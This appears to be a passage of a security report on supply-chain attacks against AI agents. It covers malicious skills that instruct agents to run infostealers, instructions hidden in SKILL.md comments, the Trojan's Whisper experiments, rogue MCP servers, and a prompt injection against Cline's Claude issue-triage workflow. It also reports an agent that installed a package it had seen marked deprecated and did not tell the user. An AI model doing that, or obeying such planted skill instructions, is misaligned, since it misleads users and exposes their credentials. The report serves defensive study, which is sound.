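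The setup guide presented Karli's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package. It told the agent to fetch a program from an address that looked like a routine server health check, run the program and delete it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program looked in 127 places for passwords and keys, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools. It then sent what it found to Karli's server.

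Karli hid the command by exploiting the normal practice of splitting long skills into several files so that the agent loads only those it needs. The main files described ordinary tasks, and the agent opened the setup guide only if Paperclip was missing. Several other skills sent the agent to the skill that contained the guide, so a reviewer could read an entire planning skill without seeing anything suspicious.

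This attack was easier to catch than AIR's in one respect. Karli changed the skill's own files, so rescanning them after each change would at least have covered the command. AIR never changed its skill, so rescanning the same files would have found nothing new.

Karli also put the infostealer into two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Others detected the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. This is a single case, but it is informative because the same attacker distributed much the same malware through both channels. PyPI is much older, and researchers and automated tools constantly check its new packages. The packages also contained the infostealer itself, while the skills contained only directions for getting it.

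### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called the installs "downloads" in a headline about victims, although the article explains that the figure does not count unique users. Zenity says it does not know how many people the attack affected.

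The total adds up the counters of several related skills. Six of them were on the trending list on 11 July, and Zenity later saw individual counters close to 300,000. Six counters of that size add up to about 1.8 million, so most of the total may be the same installations counted once per skill. One person can also install a skill on several machines, and automated systems may install it again for every job.

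Only some of these installations would have run the malware, because the agent had to open the setup guide and then follow its instructions. It normally opened the guide only when Paperclip was not yet installed. Karli added a more automatic trigger on 30 July, only three days before the removal. Few of the installations predate the malicious guide, since the six skills together had 46,600 installations on the day Karli added the guide.

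An install count therefore measures only how many requests a registry recorded. Some requests may not have come from people, some agents may never have used the skill, and the malware may have found nothing to steal. Karli may also have inflated the figure, since 2,264 installs is a lot for a three-day-old copy of someone else's project. Whether or not the count was genuine, it helped Karli by putting the skills on the trending list, where more people would see them.

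TechRadar reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, about 30% of which used Claude Code or OpenClaw to install malware. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks. A scanner has nothing to examine in an empty package, so it can catch these attacks only if the registry scans the package again when someone fills it.

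### Surveys that count different things

Estimates of the share of bad skills range from well under 1% to more than a quarter. Snyk, which sells security tools for programmers, published its ToxicSkills survey in February. The antivirus company Bitdefender examined OpenClaw skills that same month. Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for vulnerabilities in skills from two marketplaces. Live in the Future gives figures from ESET, another antivirus company, which has been scanning skills since March.

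| Survey | Skills examined | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | Early February | Confirmed malicious payloads (76) | 1.9% |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills | Early February | Malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | About 31,000 | January (published) | At least one vulnerability | About 26% |
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 | From March | Skills blocked as malicious (over 3,000) | About 0.3% |
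| ESET | The same skills | From March | Skills classed as suspicious (about 25,000) | About 2.8% |

Liu and colleagues' figure of 26% is the highest because it counts skills with vulnerabilities, whether or not they are malicious. An honest author can easily create a vulnerability, for example by writing a script that asks for more access than it needs. Only about 5% of skills showed signs that strongly suggested bad intent, so quoting 26% as the share of malicious skills wrongly includes those whose authors were merely careless.

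Snyk's own results vary widely with the definition used. Of the same 3,984 skills, 1,467 (37%) had some kind of security flaw and 534 (13%) had at least one that Snyk rated critical, but only 76 (2%) had a malicious payload that Snyk's researchers confirmed by hand.

*Technical Report* (2026), an analysis of threats from agent skills, uses categories that help explain why a flagged skill isn't always a confirmed attack. It rates suspicious downloads as critical, such as files from unknown websites, releases by unfamiliar GitHub users and password-protected ZIP archives. These are sensible warning signs, since ClawHavoc used password-protected ZIP archives. But unfamiliar GitHub users include new programmers, most of whom don't distribute malware.

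Snyk found that 1.9% of skills were malicious in early February, whereas Bitdefender found 17% and Koi found 12%. Different definitions can't fully explain the gap, since all three were looking for malice. Their samples also differed, because Snyk included skills.sh as well as ClawHub and took its sample on 5 February, after OpenClaw had begun removing the ClawHavoc skills. Duplicates like hightower6eu's probably matter even more, because one attacker or one clean-up can sharply change the share of malicious skills within days.

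ESET's share is lower partly because its sample is so large. About 60,000 skills were public at the start of the year, and by the summer ESET had scanned nearly 15 times as many. If honest authors publish skills faster than attackers do, the percentage falls even as the number of malicious skills grows. ESET counted 3,000 malicious skills and Snyk counted 76, but ESET's percentage is about a sixth of Snyk's. ESET also counted only the skills its product blocked, so the remaining 99.7% may include malicious ones it missed.

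AIR's platform filters out about 27% of the add-ons and skills it finds online, according to SiliconANGLE. AIR is choosing what to offer cautious corporate customers, many of them banks and drug companies, so the figure is a poor guide to how many skills are malicious.

These surveys can't be combined into a single rate, and an average would not be very useful to someone choosing a skill, because the risk varies with the publisher and the subject. Someone searching ClawHub for a cryptocurrency tool in the last days of January faced a much higher risk than any of these percentages, while someone installing a skill from a company they already deal with faces a lower one.

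### Why most alarms can be false

When malicious skills are rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry has 35,000 skills and 1% of them, or 350, are malicious. A scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- It catches 0.95 × 350, or about 333 malicious skills, and misses about 17.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 34,650, or about 1,733 harmless skills.
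- It raises about 2,065 alarms in all, and 333 ÷ 2,065 is about 16%.

Five out of six alarms are therefore wrong, although the scanner is right about 95% of the skills it examines. The general formula for the share of correct alarms is

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* is the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags.

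The result depends heavily on *p*. With Koi's 12%, about 72% of the same scanner's alarms would be right, compared with only about 5% with ESET's 0.3%. A scanner that looked excellent during ClawHavoc could therefore produce mostly false alarms a few months later, even with the same error rates.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching the last few malicious skills does. In the original example, catching every malicious skill would raise that share only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 66%.

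ClawHub's moderators have handled many false alarms. Steinberger writes in OpenClaw's spring account of its security work that the team closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month. About 460 of them, roughly two thirds, were rescan appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

This does not mean that two thirds of the scanner's alarms were wrong. Calculating that share would require the total number of skills it flagged, including those whose authors never appealed. Some honest authors may not have bothered to appeal, and most attackers have little reason to ask for a closer look. Still, the mistakes took up a lot of moderators' time that they could have spent on skills like Karli's.

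False alarms also teach users to click past warnings, including the few that are right, if most of the warnings they see are wrong. A registry could loosen its scanner to avoid this, but then more malicious skills would get through. The Hacker News also cites research in which scanners often disagreed because each judged a skill without considering its outside links or later changes. Running several scanners may therefore add less protection than expected, since they may all miss the same thing.

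### Instructions that reviewers don't see

A skill's author can use a comment in SKILL.md to give the agent an instruction that a person viewing the file on a web page won't see. The file is written in Markdown, which sites such as GitHub display as a formatted page. The page leaves out comments, but a model that reads the raw file receives them.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers malicious skills that exploit such differences. It follows VirusTotal's analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, one of the larger collections examined. People are more likely to submit files they suspect, so the collection is better for learning attackers' methods than for estimating how common they are.

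*Technical Report* lists other ways to hide an instruction, including Base64, unusual Unicode characters and a language the reviewer may not read. All of these are in the file, so a scanner can look for them. Attacks that unfold in stages are harder to detect. ESET found skills that looked harmless at first and became malicious only two or more stages later. One Windows script, for example, relied on a password-protected ZIP file, as ClawHavoc had.

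ESET also thinks some of the skills it detected were tests. A group of "debugging helpers" tried to give someone remote control of the machine, but only from within the local network, as a researcher might do in a lab. The same skills installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole SSH keys, so they could harm users even if the author meant them as tests.

A skill can also state its harmful instruction openly but make it sound reasonable. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) tests this on OpenClaw, where some skills can add guidance that the agent reads at startup, before the user has asked for anything. The researchers wrote guidance that described harmful actions as routine good practice. For example, the guidance might describe a tidy workspace as one without old backups, and the agent might then delete the backups when the user asks it to free some space.

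The researchers built 26 malicious skills covering 13 kinds of harm, from stealing credentials to destroying files. In a realistic programming workspace, they gave the agent 52 ordinary requests, none of which asked for the harmful action. Across six language models, the attacks succeeded between 16.0% and 64.2% of the time, and in most successful cases the agent acted without asking the user to confirm. Existing scanners, including some that use a language model to read the skill, missed 94% of the malicious skills.

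These rates come from skills that researchers designed to succeed, so they don't measure how likely a skill from a registry is to do harm. Newer models may also resist such skills better. But the rates vary widely between models, so the same skill can be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another. A registry that gives each skill a single verdict can't show this difference.

The scanners did poorly here for much the same reason they failed with AIR's skill. Skills normally include advice such as keeping a workspace tidy or trusting the official documentation, and a scanner that flagged all such advice would flag many honest authors' skills. The harm depends on what the agent does with the advice in a particular folder at a particular time, which isn't known when the scanner checks the skill.

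### Checking what the agent does

A run-time check examines the agent's actions as they happen. With AIR's skill, it could have inspected the altered page that the agent received, or stopped the agent when it tried to run a script from an unfamiliar site. With Karli's, it could have detected a newly downloaded program opening SSH keys and cloud credentials and then sending data to an unknown server, which a planning tool has no reason to do, however convincing its documentation is.

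Zenity found Karli's skills by a related method called detonation, in which researchers run a skill on an isolated machine and record what it does. This reveals behaviour that is hard to see in the skill's text, but an attacker can delay the attack until the test is over. AIR's skill would have passed a detonation test during its first weeks. The malicious code in Karli's copy of Paperclip ran only once in each folder and deleted the downloaded program after a minute, so a researcher who looked too late could have missed it.

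Checks on the user's own machine avoid this timing problem because they examine the same page and the same program that the agent uses. One approach is for software to evaluate each action before the agent carries it out. According to Steinberger, OpenClaw users who run GPT models can use OpenAI's Codex as the harness, whose Guardian feature does this.

Judging every action brings back the problem of false alarms on a larger scale. Malicious actions are much rarer than malicious skills, since even a malicious skill mostly does ordinary things. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and the checker wrongly stops 1% of them, the user gets two false alarms a day and may soon start approving every action it stops.

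Fixed limits avoid this because nobody has to judge whether an action is suspicious. An agent that builds landing pages does not need the user's SSH keys, so the user can run it in a sandbox without them. The sandbox can also restrict which sites the agent may contact. The drawback is that some legitimate skills will fail until the user grants them more access. OpenClaw's developers give much the same reason for leaving the sandbox off. *Trojan's Whisper* also recommends separating what different skills can do, enforcing rules at run time and recording where each piece of guidance came from.

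The Hacker News also recommends pinning a skill, which means keeping a specific version until someone has reviewed the next one. A user who had pinned Karli's skills on 5 July would have kept the harmless copies. Pinning would not have stopped AIR, because the page was outside the skill. A registry could cover that case by requiring authors to include installation instructions in the skill itself, where a scanner can read them and any change creates a new version.

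The simplest rule would require the harness to ask the user before the agent installs any software. AIR's skill instructed the agent not to bother the user with installation, and a model might well have obeyed. A harness that enforces the rule in its own code would have asked anyway, but a designer who had just installed the skill to use Stitch would probably have said yes.

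## Malicious and abandoned MCP servers

In September 2025, four months before ClawHavoc, an MCP server for sending email called postmark-mcp began copying every message to an address its publisher controlled. Koi, which discovered it, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Unlike most of the ClawHavoc skills, it worked without a person or model following malicious instructions.

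### postmark-mcp: one added line

Companies use Postmark to send automatic emails such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had published an official MCP server on GitHub but, according to Postmark, never on npm. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes how another developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name.

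Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind carbon copy (BCC) of every email to an outside address, which the other recipients could not see. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) calls this pattern a rug pull, in which a server changes its behaviour after gaining trust.

The change was hard to notice for several reasons:

- The agent asked the server to send a certain text to a certain person, and the server added the extra address afterwards. An approval prompt would have shown an ordinary request.
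- The server reported that it had sent the email, which was true.
- Postmark delivered the copy along with the original, so the user's computer did not have to contact an unfamiliar server.
- Email software often uses the BCC field. Semgrep points out that the package contained no disguised code or conventional malware for a scanner to recognise.

The extra address did leave a trace in users' email logs, where both Koi and Postmark told them to look.

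The publisher also seemed respectable. Koi found a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept working and sending the emails.

### Two days of good behaviour

Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, and Postmark says the attacker "built trust over 15 versions". In this case, those versions came out within about two days. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* supports these dates, since its pages show versions 1.0.9 and 1.0.18 coming out about two days apart. A high version number is therefore weak evidence of long maintenance, because a developer can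 publish many versions in an afternoon.

Koi reports 1,500 downloads "every single week", while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Both figures can be right, because the package was only about ten days old when Koi reported it on 25 September, but the weekly figure cannot describe a long period.

Koi then estimated that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the attacker would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. The estimate counts every active download as a different organisation. With up to 19 versions published in a few days, automated scanners could account for a large part of the downloads. Koi calls the estimate a guess and names no victim.

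Some users were affected without installing anything new. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) explains that people commonly set their harness to run the latest version of a server, so these users' harnesses switched to the malicious version automatically. Pinning a version, which also protects against skills that change after review, would have helped only those who installed the package in its first two days, because later users would have pinned a malicious version.

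Semgrep's advice to use the genuine server from GitHub would have worked for anyone who knew which server was genuine, but names are not a reliable way to tell. When *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* came out, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI had two unofficial packages with "slack-mcp-server" in their names.

### Malware that runs before the first tool call

Two fake MCP servers did their damage much faster. They posed as tools for checking a user's points and trading volume on Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards giveaways. The security company Apiiro published its analysis on 26 November 2026, and The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) covered it a week later.

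The user had to find a server on GitHub, copy it and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the attack then went as follows:

1. The agent started the server, as it would any local MCP server.
2. A decorator on the server's main function started a hidden task in the background.
3. About 18 seconds later, the task downloaded an encrypted program and loaded it into memory.
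4. That program, an infostealer called Beretta, ran, and a second program disguised as part of the Edge browser appeared on the disk.

The second program monitors the clipboard. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, the program replaces that address with one of 23 belonging to the attackers. Beretta itself looks for data from about 200 browsers, wallets and other programs, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

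All of this happened before the agent made its first tool call, so a defence that inspects only tool calls would have had nothing to inspect, and refusing the first call would have been too late. With postmark-mcp, the same defence would have inspected a harmless call, because the server added the BCC address after receiving it. In both cases the server's own code did the dangerous part, which the agent never sees.

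The key decision is whether to start the server at all, and what access to give it. A sandbox that kept the fake exchange tools away from the user's files, clipboard and most of the internet would have stopped much of their attack. Sandboxing would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed only the email service it was supposed to use. To catch it, someone would have had to compare the emails actually sent with those the agent requested, or review the code of each new version.

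Malware that runs at start-up predates MCP. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign against developers in which malicious code ran when the victim started a downloaded project's server. Coding agents give developers another convenient reason to start a stranger's program, and may start it again every time the developer opens the agent.

### Fake popularity on GitHub

The attackers attracted users by manipulating GitHub's search. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make, and one of the operation's projects came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the projects it measured, 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look actively developed.

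Scanners that check packages on npm or PyPI missed the servers because the servers ran directly from a copied GitHub project. GitHub had removed 17 of the operation's projects by the day Apiiro published, but ThreatRoundup reports that the attackers were still adding more two days later.

The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, at mid-November prices and excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. This figure does not measure what victims lost, and Apiiro doesn't give a number of victims. It also can't be attributed to the MCP servers, because most of the operation's 36 live projects were trading bots, wallet tools and similar programs.

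Other attackers had used fake MCP servers on GitHub earlier in the year. Straiker analysed a copied connector for the Oura health ring that installed an infostealer in January. Island, which sells a browser for companies, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. These fake skills and servers appeared more than 600 times in public catalogues of AI tools. Island warns that an agent searching for a new tool could find one by itself and select it based on its fake stars and tidy documentation, without a person checking it.

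### MCPhantom: servers that nobody maintains

An agent can also choose a server that is dangerous even though no attacker was involved. In November 2026, the security research group Glow Labs described coding agents installing deprecated MCP servers, which their developers have told people to stop using, and named the pattern MCPhantom. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes a typical case. A developer asked for "a GitHub MCP" without naming a package. GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent installed an old, archived example server from Anthropic.

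Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The pattern occurred in Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and other products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% describes who picked the name in those sessions. It doesn't measure how often agents pick deprecated servers, and could be the same even if agents picked one in only one installation out of a thousand.

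Download counts show that the old servers are still widely used. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted had more than 17.3 million npm downloads after July 2025, and five were among npm's hundred most popular MCP packages. Some of these downloads may have come from people copying the package names from old guides, so the share that agents chose is unknown.

Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent use the server to start a different program instead of the browser, which lets the attacker run any command. The harness allows this because the user has already approved web browsing. Unlike with the two malicious servers, the harmful instruction passes through a tool call, so a check that reads the details of each call might catch it.

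The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the project in May 2025, and they plan no fix. Glow Labs had seen no attacks. The flaws have no CVEs, so vulnerability scanners do not report them. Many scanners would miss the servers anyway, because they look for software listed in a project's files, but an agent can start an MCP server directly with npx.

Telling the agent to check a package before installing it may not help. According to Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen, in one session the agent checked npm, received the reply "This package is deprecated", installed it anyway and did not tell the user. A harness could enforce the check in its own code by refusing deprecated packages or warning the user, but it would still miss abandoned packages that npm does not list as deprecated. The maintainers of the browser server said only that they would consider marking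 it as deprecated.

Cohen's other suggestions are harder to carry out. Retraining models to stop producing old package names is expensive. Fixing the flaws would protect everyone who still uses the servers, but it depends on maintainers who have stopped work. Any fix would also have to be published under the old package name to reach them.

### Package names that models invent

MCPhantom resembles an older problem in which a model recommends a package that does not exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains how attackers can exploit this. They ask popular models many programming questions, collect the invented package names that recur, and publish malware under those names. When a model later recommends one of these packages to someone else, the agent can install it.

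The practice is known as slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It is related to typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names and wait for someone to mistype.

| | Deprecated server | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Where the name comes from | The model's training data, where it was once good advice | The model made it up |
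| Who published the package | Its original, honest developers | Nobody, until an attacker registers the name |
| What the attacker has to do | Exploit a flaw that nobody will fix | Predict the name and publish malware under it |
| Does it help to check that the package exists? | No | Only until the attacker registers it |

A 2024 study cited in *PackMonitor* found that 19.7% of the packages models recommended did not exist, and it collected 205,474 different invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the same prompts on newer models, compared the results with the 2024 study, and concluded that the problem persists.

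Models can also reject an invented name when a user supplies one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a locally run coding model by asking it to use ten made-up packages. The model proposed one under its exact name and chose a real package instead in six cases. In the other three, it switched to a similar name that the researchers also considered unsafe, such as "fastyaml" for "fastyamlparser". Ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate, and a model that rejects a user's invented name may still use one it generated itself.

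Someone can also publish a package under a name that differs slightly from a genuine one. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded an npm package that used the name of an official MCP server for databases without its scope prefix. Any person or model that left off the prefix would have installed it. The package sent the computer's name, the current folder and a few version details to an outside address. It took no passwords, so it may have been a test of how many would make the mistake.

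### OX Security's survey of public servers

Many MCP servers run remotely, where users can't inspect them. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, October 2026), written by OX Security's research lead, presents the company's survey of 15,465 server listings from five registries. After removing duplicates, OX had 5,095 host names, on which it based its percentages.

OX Security found that none of the registries vetted servers before listing them. In its more direct test earlier in the year, 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Vetting would also be less effective for remote servers than for packages, because a remote server's operator can publish one version of the code and run another.

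Automated vetting of MCP servers raises false alarms, as the skill scanners do. In June 2025, VirusTotal (2025) had a Gemini model review 17,845 GitHub projects that looked like MCP servers. The model flagged about 1,400 (nearly 8%), but many were just badly written.

| OX's finding | Share of host names | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| No longer lead to any server address | 2.3% | 117 |
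| Run through consumer tunnels | 0.45% | 23 |
| On expired domains that anyone can register | 0.1% | 6 |

The server location in the first row is of little use for judging safety. Being in Germany does not make a server more likely to be malicious, though a company may have legal reasons to keep its data in one country.

Consumer tunnels relay traffic to a personal computer, as Cloudflare Tunnel can for an OpenClaw gateway. Developers use them to show unfinished work to colleagues. A publicly listed MCP server behind one probably runs on someone's own machine, perhaps at home. Even if the owner is honest, the safety of users' data depends on how well they protect the machine, and the server goes offline when they close the laptop.

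### How someone can take over an expired domain

Nobody owns a domain name permanently. Its holder pays a yearly fee, and if the payments stop, the name eventually becomes available to anyone. OX found that the six expired domains would cost $4 to $12 a year each. An attacker could take over the server's identity without breaking into anything:

1. The attacker registers the expired name and points it at their own machine.
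2. They obtain a valid encryption certificate, which requires only proof that they control the domain.
3. They run an MCP server that offers the same tools as the old one.
4. Any agent that still has the old address in its settings connects to the attacker's server.

The attacker then receives whatever the agents send, including any access tokens in the requests. They can also put prompt injections in the tool descriptions and results. To run programs directly on the user's machine, they would need a flaw like the one in mcp-remote. The registry still shows the old listing and any reputation it had.

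OX does not report that anyone has done this, and six names out of 5,095 is a small number. The danger depends on how many agents still call them. A researcher could find out by registering all six, for at most $72 a year, and counting the requests.

Attackers can take over old GitHub account names in a similar way. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 1,379 dead links to servers across four registries, as well as 304 listed servers or accounts whose GitHub addresses redirected because the owner had renamed the account. An attacker could register the old name and recreate the project at the address listed in the registry. This affects people who install the server after the takeover, whereas a new domain owner can also reach people who set it up long before.

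Abandonment is hard to measure in a single survey because servers appear and disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 public MCP servers in one scan, but 193 of them (42%) were unreachable about three days later. Many were probably short-lived projects on shared hosting. OX's 2.3% may therefore include names that now work again and omit others that have since failed.

Checking a server once, at installation, is therefore not enough. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking mainly the entries that changed most in the past misses too many later changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and regularly checking every entry. That would catch a changed description, but not an attacker who buys an expired domain and leaves the registry entry unchanged.

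## Trusted packages taken over: Nx, Cline, LiteLLM and MemTensor

A developer who avoids unknown publishers and abandoned servers can still install malware if an attacker takes over a package they already use. This happened to four projects between August 2025 and September 2026: Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript programs; Cline, an open-source coding agent; LiteLLM, a library for calling language models; and MemTensor's memory software, which includes a plugin for OpenClaw. ClawHavoc's skills were malicious from the start, so a careful user could have checked who published them. The same check would have reassured users of these four packages, because the malicious releases appeared under the real project's name, like any routine update.

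npm and PyPI accept a new release from anyone who presents the publisher's access token. Many projects leave publishing to a release pipeline, a series of automated jobs that test, build and upload the software. GitHub calls these jobs workflows and runs them on temporary machines. The project stores the token as a secret, and the pipeline passes it to the job that publishes. An attacker who gets a command of their own into that job, or into any other job that can see the secret, can copy the token and publish from anywhere. They don't have to change the code on the project's main branch, where a reviewer would be most likely to notice.

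| | Way to the publishing token | Malicious release available for | Usual downloads | The agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | A command in the title of a proposed change | 4 to 5 hours | About 6 million a week | The malware asked it to look for secrets |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably an instruction to the AI that sorted bug reports | 8 hours | About 90,000 a week | It was the likely way in, and another agent was the payload |
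| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A poisoned security scanner | 40 minutes | About 96 million a month | Agent software brought the library with it |
| MemTensor, September 2026 | Altered release workflows | Somewhere between hours and five days | Unknown | It started the malware during normal work |

### Nx: a search by the victim's own AI tools

On 21 August 2025, Nx's developers added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. It copied each title into a shell command, so a title that contained a command of its own could make the workflow run it. GitHub normally keeps strangers' pull requests away from a project's secrets, but the developers had used a setting that ran this check with the project's own permissions. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, describes what followed:

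1. The attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title. The command copied a GitHub token that could change the project's files. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new projects in February 2023, but Nx was older and still had the previous setting.
2. With that token, the attacker created a branch, a separate version of the code, in which their own script replaced one that the publishing workflow runs.
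3. They started the publishing workflow on that branch. It gave their script the npm token, and the script sent the token out.
4. They deleted the branch and the records of the run, then used the npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages.

According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out the flaw on social media about six hours after it appeared. The developers tried to remove the workflow the next day, but attackers could still reach it, and one took the token on 24 August. The malicious packages went up two days later. npm had removed them all four hours after that, according to Nx, or just over five, according to Kurmi (2025) in *s1ngularity*.

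npm ran the malware as soon as it installed the package. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* lists GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, files of API keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the things it stole. The malware also checked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and asked any it found to search the disk for sensitive files. Kurmi, who works for the security company StepSecurity, calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools. The method has obvious attractions for an attacker, because a coding agent can already read the user's files and scanners rarely flag plain English.

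It is much less clear how well this worked. Strumpflohner writes only that the packages "attempted to use local AI tools", and doesn't report how many attempts succeeded or were refused. The subtitle of *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) describes 2,180 developers as "hacked by their own AI assistants", which goes well beyond this evidence. Malware can copy a GitHub token without using a model, and a stolen token was enough to expose an account.

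The losses are unusually well documented because the malware uploaded the stolen data to new public projects in the victims' GitHub accounts, where researchers could count it and other criminals could take it. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of cloud and npm credentials and about 20,000 files, according to BeyondMachines. Someone then used stolen tokens to make victims' private projects public. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz found that this second wave affected more than 190 users or organisations and over 3,000 projects, but could not tell whether the same attacker was responsible. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* gives later totals of 2,180 accounts, 7,200 projects and 2,349 credentials.

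Nx has about 6 million installs a week, or roughly 140,000 in an average four-hour period. The 2,180 accounts are equal to about 1.5% of that. Many of those installs would have been of older versions, and many others on automated machines with no GitHub login to steal.

### Cline: an AI that read strangers' bug reports

Cline's developers had an agent inside their own pipeline. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone with a GitHub account can post, and sorted it. They also let Claude run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" and explains how an attacker could get from an issue to the publishing tokens:

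1. The attacker posts an issue whose title contains a prompt injection. Claude follows the instruction and runs the attacker's code.
2. The sorting job can read the project's code and edit issues, but it cannot publish anything. However, it shares a cache with the job that releases a test version every night. A cache is a store of files that saves later jobs from downloading or building them again. The attacker fills it until GitHub discards the genuine files, then adds altered ones in their place.
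3. The nightly job loads the altered files, and the attacker's code runs where the publishing tokens are.

Restricting the sorting job's permissions therefore did not isolate it. The restriction limited only what the job could do to the project directly, and the attack went through files that another job relied on.

Khan, who had spotted the Nx flaw, reported this one privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until he published it on 9 February. The developers removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing their tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, because it did not list the one that had been exposed. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0.

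SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* presents the prompt injection and the release as a single attack. This is the most likely explanation. Cline says the token was exposed and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in its nightly workflows. But Cline does not identify an issue containing the injection or say when the token was stolen, so the link between the AI workflow and the unauthorised release is an inference.

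The release contained the same Cline program as before, plus an instruction to install the latest version of OpenClaw. OSV, which reproduces Cline's advisory, dates the malicious release to 3:26 a.m. Pacific time and the corrected one to 11:23 a.m. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* puts the downloads at about 4,000. CSO Online's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* (2026) gives Cline's usual rate as about 90,000 a week, which would be around 4,300 in the eight hours between the two releases. The downloads therefore look like ordinary traffic, including automated installations. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, though, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

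Cline found no stolen user data and writes that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". CSO Online considers the unwanted installation potentially very dangerous, because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and connects to many messaging services. Cline is closer to the truth about this release, because the added instruction only installed OpenClaw, and an installed copy with no running gateway, model key or connected accounts is of little use to an attacker. But there was still some risk, because OpenClaw can run any command by default and a user who didn't know it was installed would not have kept it updated. The attacker could also have used the same token to publish an infostealer.

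Removing shell access would have blocked the first step of this attack, but other projects have built similar workflows. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe a comparable route from the workflow that labelled issues for OpenAI's Codex to the package OpenAI publishes.

### LiteLLM: a poisoned scanner and a library beneath many agents

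LiteLLM lets programs call models from many companies through a single interface, so the makers of agent frameworks and MCP servers often build on it. Their users may have LiteLLM installed without having heard of it. The attackers reached it through Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities.

Integrity360 traces the chain to late February 2026, when an autonomous AI bot called "hackerbot-claw" exploited a badly configured pull-request workflow in Trivy's project and stole a powerful GitHub token. On 19 March, the hacking group TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to release a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

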